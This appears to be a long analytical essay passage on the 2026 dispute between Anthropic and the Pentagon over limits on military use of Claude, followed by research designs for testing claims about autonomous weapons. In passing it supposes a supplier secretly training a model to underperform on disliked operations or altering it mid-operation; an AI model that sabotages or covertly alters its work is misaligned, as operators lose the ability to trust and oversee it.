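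Updates matter more for AI than for most weapons, such as artillery shells, because models become outdated quickly. A model from 2024 is far behind its successors. An army that wants to keep up has to accept a newly trained model every few months, and each one gives the supplier another chance to influence how the AI behaves.

Several companies may be involved in giving an officer access to an AI model. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) explains that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, although taxpayers funded its development, and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven has included Claude and language models from other companies, and American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents such technology.

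A supplier has less leverage if the military can replace it. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

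That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the California court's order, it gave a different reason for each. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, so a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and if so, a promise to obey the law isn't enough.

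In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised the "exquisite capabilities" of Anthropic's model, Claude, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the same company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

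Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Both men allowed up to six months for the changeover, so the military could still use Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

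Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled out Claude's reported work in Maven. Maven suggests targets, and the military says humans make the final decisions, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do with Claude later and who could stop it.

### The case against Anthropic

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. His reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later retreated from the claim that the company could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

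Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that the company's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's concern about emergencies was reasonable, because a commander who has to phone a company during a missile attack depends on somebody outside the chain of command.

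Michael's third complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

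The Pentagon did not always behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

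The final rulings also went opposite ways.

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a provision on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
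| Advance notice | The government should have given it | Urgency allowed the government to give notice afterwards |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

The different laws explain part of the conflict. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The broader one covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean to decline to allow, so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic had no off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the majority said the Pentagon could not avoid updates by using AI "trapped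 in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the label for deliberate subversion by deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin cited the memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals judges thought Anthropic's refusal explained the exclusion. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the public criticism led to the exclusion, because Amodei refused the demand and criticised it in the same public statement. In California, the government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance, regardless of the contract's terms. If that fear was justified, signing the contract would not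 have removed the risk, and the same fear should apply to suppliers that did sign.

Anthropic's designation under the other law remained after the August ruling, so the ruling changed less than it seemed to. Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had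 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that his many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon has since made deals with other AI companies that "appear to" give it more control over how it uses their models. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence about the contract because OpenAI is a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

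Replacing Claude took months. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, and the Maven work much earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. In late October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement, but the press reports they cite about its difficulties date from March.

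When companies compete to supply military AI, one company's refusal constrains the government less and so protects the public less. If a government has only one possible supplier, and that supplier has a 50% chance of refusing some use, the government has the same chance of having to do without. If there are five equally good suppliers with those odds, and they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. But real companies watch one another, and a supplier that has seen Anthropic punished may be less willing to refuse.

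### Who should set the limits?

Michael concluded that nobody can put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon. On this view, only elected governments should set the rules of war, because voters can punish a president for a bad decision but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more limited argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses.

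That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. "Lawful" may also be a loose limit in practice. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, the government's own lawyers are usually the first to judge what is legal, and secrecy can keep voters from learning what those lawyers decided.

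Anthropic holds that a company may refuse some uses of its product. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic also knows better than most buyers where Claude fails, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. An open refusal isn't shirking in Feaver's sense, because the government knows about it and can respond. Secretly training a model to do poor work on operations the company disliked would be shirking, and much harder to detect.

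However, the limits that companies set may not last. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security users. It could loosen them again under financial pressure or new management, and the public would have no vote on that either.

The remaining option is for legislatures to decide. A law applies to every supplier and stays in force when a president or a chief executive leaves. It would also work with the Pentagon's preferred contract, which allows "all lawful uses", because any use Congress banned would no longer be lawful.

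| Who sets the limits | Answers to | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| President and defence secretary | Voters, Congress and the courts | Voters can replace a first-term president; Congress can impeach either; the president can dismiss the secretary |
| Company executives | Owners, employees, customers and the courts | The company's board; the Pentagon can only change supplier |
| Members of Congress | Voters and the courts | Voters, every two years in the House and every six in the Senate |

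Congress is the institution that voters control most regularly, but it has been slow to act. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require human judgment, a phrase it does not define, only in the use of force, so the requirement would not address Anthropic's objection to surveillance. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the annual defence bill.

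Congress would also need a way to find out whether the military was obeying. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, particularly the data systems. This would cost more at first, but officials who understand a model can better explain to Congress what it does.

### What Americans think

On 25 February, the day before Amodei's refusal, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When asked to choose, a smaller majority, 53%, would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic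 surveillance, while 29% would require them to give the military full access.

These views may not be firm, since 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Respondents had little trust in any institution to make decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted, at 22%, followed by the military and AI companies at 14% each.

Two weeks later, after Trump and Hegseth had acted, Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March and found that opinion was sharply partisan (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026).

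| Group | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
| Military families | 44% | 35% |

Change Research's own figures for Republicans contradict its claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". In the February survey, 65% of Republicans had agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits. The questions and samples differ, but many Republicans may accept the general principle and still back Hegseth against a particular company.

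A more general question in the March survey included compromise as an option. It concerned what should happen when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes, and it named neither side. 42% of respondents said the company should decide, 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. Congress does not seem to have been among the options, because the people who called for congressional oversight had chosen "something else". The survey therefore gives little indication of how many voters would prefer legislators to decide.

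### Suppliers and armies in other countries

Much of the American case depends on American institutions. Anthropic could sue under constitutional protections for free speech, and one court ruled against a sitting president's policy during a war. A company in a country without independent courts would have less chance of defending a refusal. The argument for leaving the rules to the government is stronger in a parliamentary democracy, because parliament can remove a government between elections if it objects to how ministers use AI.

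The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so no regulator could enforce it in a dispute over a company's refusal of a military use. Constantin concludes that a European company that refused would have only its contract to rely on, and that Europe "cannot have this argument at all". The second claim goes too far, because the company could still take a contract dispute to court and national parliaments could pass their own laws on military AI.

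Countries that buy military AI from abroad have a harder time controlling it. Palantir licenses Maven to American allies, whose voters can't remove the company's executives or the US officials who might pressure them. An ally could protect itself against a sudden cut-off by insisting on a copy of the model that the supplier can't switch off, and by keeping a second supplier ready. It would still have little say in how either company trained the next version.

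## What evidence could settle the claims?

Researchers outside the armed forces usually can't watch officers use targeting software, and many of the events they would like to study are rare or have never happened. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) presents wargames as one way around this problem. Surveys and records of real incidents can also help, but each method provides evidence on a different part of the question.

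### Why real cases rarely give a clear answer

According to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), a standard dataset lists 482 international crises from 1918 to 2016. That is about five a year worldwide. Only some involved great powers, and the period ends before most of the weapons now in dispute existed.

More cases wouldn't settle whether autonomous weapons cause war, because states that automate differ from those that don't. A government that expects a war, for example, has a reason to buy autonomous weapons. If it then fights, the weapons and the war will appear together in the data even if the weapons didn't help cause it. Comparing the same country before and after it automates removes some of these differences. But autonomy tends to arrive with cheaper drones, better sensors and faster communications, and any of these could cause a rise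 in border clashes.

Outsiders also can't see how much people were involved in an incident. An uncrewed aircraft looks the same whether a pilot or a program chooses its targets, and CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of rules for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, lists this among the things a rival could not readily verify. Misclassifying incidents makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose 2% of encounters with remotely piloted aircraft escalate, compared with 10% of encounters with autonomous aircraft, and both kinds of encounter are equally common. If observers put 30% of each kind in the wrong group, they will record rates of 4.4% and 7.6%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to about 3, so researchers would need roughly six times as many cases to detect it.

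### How many cases are enough?

Suppose two rivals' autonomous aircraft meet 60 times without escalating. If each encounter independently had a probability p of escalating, the probability of 60 encounters without escalation would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 4.6% for p = 5%. Those 60 encounters therefore only just rule out a 5% escalation rate at the usual 95% confidence level. At 60 encounters a year, that rate would mean an average of three escalations a year.

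By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n encounters, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 when p is small. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 encounters without the event, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300.

Comparing two kinds of weapon takes more cases still. The number needed in each group is approximately

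n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The figure 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding one that does. For rates of 2% and 10%, the formula gives 134, and a slightly more careful calculation gives about 140. The table uses the more careful version.

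| True escalation rates | Games needed per group | Games in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 | 124 |
| 2% and 10% | about 140 | about 280 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | about 2,280 |

At five crises a year, it would take nearly 60 years to accumulate 280, even if every one were suitable. Most wargame studies are also far too small. Lin-Greenberg's seven games on the loss of an aircraft could reveal a difference between 0% and 100%, but not between 2% and 10%. With four players to a team, 280 such games would need 1,120 people but yield only 280 observations, because each team makes one decision.

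One of the larger studies, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, concerned cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, which were split among four versions of the game, with about 29 teams in each. A comparison of two versions could reliably detect a rise from 10% of teams to a little over 40%, but not a much smaller one.

That study also offers a way to learn more from rare events. In the milder of its two scenarios, no team chose a nuclear attack, but a third put their nuclear forces on alert. Alerts are common enough to compare between versions. Researchers would still have to show that alerts make an attack more likely, since a government may also raise its alert level to deter one.

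### A wargame that separates danger from decision

Running 280 games is feasible online. Letchford and colleagues designed SIGNAL, a game about three invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. They reported 461 online games and 26 games of a board version. An online game took one hour, and a board game took four hours. Software enforced the rules and recorded every move, so no referee could influence the result.

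The online format may change how people play. The country without nuclear weapons won about a third of the online games but considerably more than its share of the board games, and Letchford and colleagues could not tell whether people had played differently or whether 26 games were too few. A sensible study would therefore run most of its games online and repeat some in person with officers to see whether the results are similar.

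To separate removal from danger from removal from the decision, researchers need all four combinations.

| | A person approves each shot | Software selects and fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew of four on board** | 70 games | 70 games |
| **Nobody on board** | 70 games | 70 games |

In each game, two teams would play rival governments whose patrol aircraft meet over a disputed strait. Before any incident, the researchers would count how many patrols each team sent and how close they flew, to test whether governments take more risks when their aircraft have no crew. Halfway through, one side's aircraft would sink a patrol boat by mistake and kill four sailors. The researchers would then record how the other side responded.

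Comparing the rows gives the effect of having a crew, and comparing the columns gives the effect of letting software decide. Each comparison uses all 280 games, with 140 on each side. To test whether autonomy matters more when nobody is on board, researchers would need about four times as many games, assuming this extra effect is as large as the others.

The experiment could also vary speed by making the aircraft wait ten minutes between shots in half the games of each kind. That would make eight versions of 35 games each, with 140 games still on each side of every main comparison. If escalation fell with the delay but not with human approval, the remedy would be to slow the weapons rather than to require more human approval.

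The aircraft should cost the same and carry the same weapons in every version of the game, so that players don't treat the uncrewed one as disposable. Afterwards, the researchers should ask players what they had assumed about the mission. Players also shouldn't know which round is the last, because they could attack in that round without fear of retaliation.

A perfectly designed wargame could show that removing the crew halves the number of military responses among its players, but it couldn't establish how often real crises would escalate, because players don't face real deaths or the end of their careers. Adding thousands of runs with language models wouldn't solve this problem, because those runs measure how the models behave.

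### Surveys of strangers and surveys of the same people

A survey experiment is the cheapest way to find out whether people blame the armed forces for what a machine did. It can identify how a description affects people's answers. Letchford and colleagues note the usual doubts about whether the participants are the right people, whether they take in the detail that varies between descriptions, and whether a short text can immerse them in a crisis.

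The nine-country survey measured approval of different uses of AI. A test of trust should describe one deadly mistake and separately vary whether the aircraft had a crew, whether a person or software picked the target, and whether a named commander accepted responsibility. It should then use Gallup's question about confidence in the military, so researchers can compare the answers with the long-running polls. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 people in each group, or some 3,100 in all. That is expensive for a survey but far easier to arrange than 280 wargames.

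The researchers should ask the same people the question again a month later. If the effect has gone by then, the experiment measured a passing reaction rather than a loss of trust.

Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, are better suited to measuring the effects of real events. Gallup interviews a new sample each year, so part of any change between its polls comes from differences in who was sampled. A panel compares each person's answer with their own earlier one. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the margin of error for the change between Gallup's last two polls would fall from nearly six points to about two and a half.

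The panel has to be set up before the event, because nobody can predict a mistaken strike. The panel alone also can't establish cause, because people who follow the news about a strike differ from those who don't, and other events happen in the same month. Researchers could partly address this by giving a random half of the panel an accurate summary of an official report as soon as it appears, then comparing the two halves. If the Pentagon ever publishes its findings on Minab, they could do this within days. The summary would have less effect on people who already knew its contents, so the experiment would measure the effect of learning the details, not of the strike itself.

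Survey panels lose members over time, and those who stay may start to pay more attention to military news because they expect questions about it. Adding new people in each round would reveal part of this problem.

### Comparing real incidents in pairs

Matched cases are real incidents that are similar except in the feature being studied. The two Turkish shootdowns of 2015 came close, since only one of the aircraft had a pilot, but the aircraft also differed in value. Pairs like this can show how a decision was made, especially once archives open. They can't show how often incidents escalate, because researchers choose them from incidents they have heard of, and those that escalated are more likely to be well known.

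Incidents involving drones are hard to count and to compare with those involving crewed aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea before colliding with it, and the drone was lost. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this conduct would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement between the two countries if the drone had had a crew, so a count of breaches would miss it. Comparing only the American responses to incidents with crewed and uncrewed aircraft would also overlook the possibility that the Russian pilot would have treated a crewed aircraft differently.

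A better study would start with every recorded encounter in one area, such as the Black Sea, including the uneventful ones. The researchers would pair encounters by country, month, mission and aircraft value before looking at what happened next. People who didn't know whether an aircraft had a crew would then rate how severe each response was. This would mostly test the effect of removing people from danger. To test the effect of removing them from the decision, the researchers would also need to know who or what had been in control, which only the operators can tell them.

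### What would count for and against each claim

The claims about war and civil-military relations each contain two arguments that need different data, so the table treats them separately.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed weapons make force easier to use | Governments approve uncrewed attacks after rejecting crewed ones on the same target | Uncrewed missions replace crewed ones and the total stays level | Proposed missions, including rejected ones | Defence ministries and leaders' offices |
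| Fast, autonomous weapons make crises escalate | More encounters escalate when software may fire alone, with crew and cost held equal | Rates are equal or lower over several hundred encounters or games | Timed sensor and firing records from both sides; game records | Rival armed forces; universities and research institutes |
| Autonomy erodes trust in armed forces | Confidence falls more after software's mistake than after a person's | Confidence falls equally, or only when nobody takes responsibility | Survey experiments; panels that began before the event | Universities and polling companies |
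| Fewer soldiers at risk loosen society's hold on war | Voters and legislators question a war less when casualties are low, given the same aims and cost | They question it just as much | Votes, hearings, polls and casualty figures | Parliaments, polling companies and defence ministries |
| Obedient machines remove a check on rulers | Officers carry out doubtful orders with machines that they would delay or refuse with soldiers | They object as often in both cases | Orders, objections and delays in exercises and real cases | Military academies, armed forces and courts |

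Researchers should decide how large a difference matters before they see the results. Otherwise, critics can call any small increase a danger, and defenders can find reassurance in any study that fails to detect one. A result that isn't statistically significant counts against a claim only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

The claim in the last row is the hardest to test ethically. An academy could give officers an exercise in which an order gradually looks less lawful, and vary whether they command soldiers or drones. The officers would need to know in advance that some exercises involve doubtful orders. They would also know that nobody could be shot or court-martialled, so the exercise could show whether commanding drones changes how readily officers object, but not how many would object in a real coup.

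### Reporting near misses

Much of the data in the table exists but is secret. Civil aviation offers one model for releasing it. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than the regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally does not punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly. Investigators can then learn from dangerous events in which nobody died.

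For autonomous weapons, a near miss might be a drone that loses its link beside a border, or an operator who stops an attack on a misidentified aircraft. Such events should be far more common than escalation. If remotely piloted patrols recorded 30 near misses in 10,000 flight hours and autonomous patrols recorded 60 in the same number of hours, the difference would be too large to put down to chance, even if nobody fired a shot. The comparison needs flight hours as well as near-miss reports, because a fleet that flies more will have more near misses.

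Voluntary reports of near misses would be biased in favour of fully autonomous aircraft, because these have no pilot, on board or remote, to notice a close call and report it. Armed forces would have to collect these aircraft's near misses automatically from sensor records.

Militaries could also test the software in "shadow mode", where it receives the same sensor data as a human crew and records when it would have fired, without controlling the weapon. Analysts could compare its choices with the crew's and later establish which were right. This would isolate the effect of removing people from the decision without exposing anyone to the result. It couldn't show how an enemy would have reacted to the shots the program would have fired.

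### Releasing logs of human approvals

A log of review times and rejected targets may reveal how an army finds its targets, so a defence ministry could publish only totals, after a delay of perhaps a year. Auditors with security clearances would check the full log and report to parliament.

The public would need assurance that nobody had edited the log after a scandal. One method is to publish a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single character. Nobody can learn anything about the targets from the code. Years later, an auditor can calculate it again to check whether the file has changed. This method can't detect entries that were false from the start, so auditors would also need to compare the log with other records, such as those kept by the software.

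Small samples also limit what these logs can show. If an army plants 60 false targets in its exercises and the reviewers catch all of them, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

### An agreement on incidents between machines

Secret records kept by one side give an incomplete account of an encounter. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems in the field. He models it on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to announce certain movements, and set up regular consultations.

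An earlier and more detailed version by Horowitz and Paul Scharre (CNAS, 2021) suggests rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet foreign forces. States could also give notice of deployments in disputed areas, consult each other after incidents and set up a hotline for use during them. The rules would apply to outward behaviour, such as how close a drone comes, which a rival can observe without seeing the drone's code.

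Good rules would give each side its own reasons to keep them. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state declaring that its autonomous ship will fire back if attacked but never fire first. If every state did the same, no autonomous ship would shoot first, provided the software recognised an attack correctly. They also warn that a rule fails when breaking it brings too great an advantage. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to follow the old rules for stopping ships risked being attacked, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

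The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, according to CNAS, but Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz calls the reduction in the risk of accidental conflict mild. The United States and China already have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, from 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. Either side might also drop the rules in a serious crisis, when they would matter most.

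The agreement would help researchers mainly by producing two independent lists of the same events. Suppose the United States records 40 incidents, China records 30, and 20 appear on both lists. China has recorded half of the incidents on the American list. If it also recorded half of all incidents, the true total is 60, so 10 appear on neither list. This method probably underestimates the total, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. A rise in reports after the agreement might mean better reporting rather than more danger.

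Both governments would have reasons to share little. Horowitz notes that disclosure could reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. Chinese experts have worried that inspections favour the stronger side. China tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust. A state may also provoke a rival's drone just to see how it reacts, and an incident report would then give that state even more information.

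The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 are a possible forum for sharing data. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither has enforcement or verification, and treats both as voluntary measures to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. States are not close to accepting a binding duty to share data. At the UN weapons conference in November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

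Little groundwork exists either. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

### What researchers could learn by 2030

The claim about trust is the easiest to test. Survey experiments could show within a year or two whether people's confidence in the military depends on who chose the target or on who is accountable for the choice. A panel survey could begin now, but it could measure an event's effect on trust only after one occurred. Armed forces could find out within months how often their reviewers catch planted false targets, but others would learn the result only if the armed forces were willing to publish it.

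The four-way wargame might take two to four years, mainly because qualified players are scarce. It would give decent evidence about what people recommend when a crew is missing or when software has fired. Evidence from real encounters would take longer. If two rivals had 40 comparable encounters a year, split evenly between autonomous and remotely piloted aircraft, they would reach 280 seven years after they began keeping proper records. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% would take 57 years.

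Researchers can only partly test whether autonomous weapons weaken society's ability to restrain war. They can measure whether legislators ask fewer questions about a war with few casualties, but they can't observe the wars that a government would have started with different weapons. Historians may learn from leaders' papers, decades later, that a shortage of soldiers or fear of casualties stopped an attack.

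Some questions may never have a statistical answer. Coups in established democracies are too rare and too different from one another to compare those that used obedient machines with those that did not. Nuclear war is also too rare to study this way. No country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, so by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3.7% a year, assuming it has stayed constant. If automation doubled the annual risk from 0.5% to 1%, a study with 80% power would need about 4,700 years of observation with automation and as many without it. Researchers can only test individual steps that could lead to nuclear war, for instance by sending a simulated false alarm to officers on duty and recording how many believe it.
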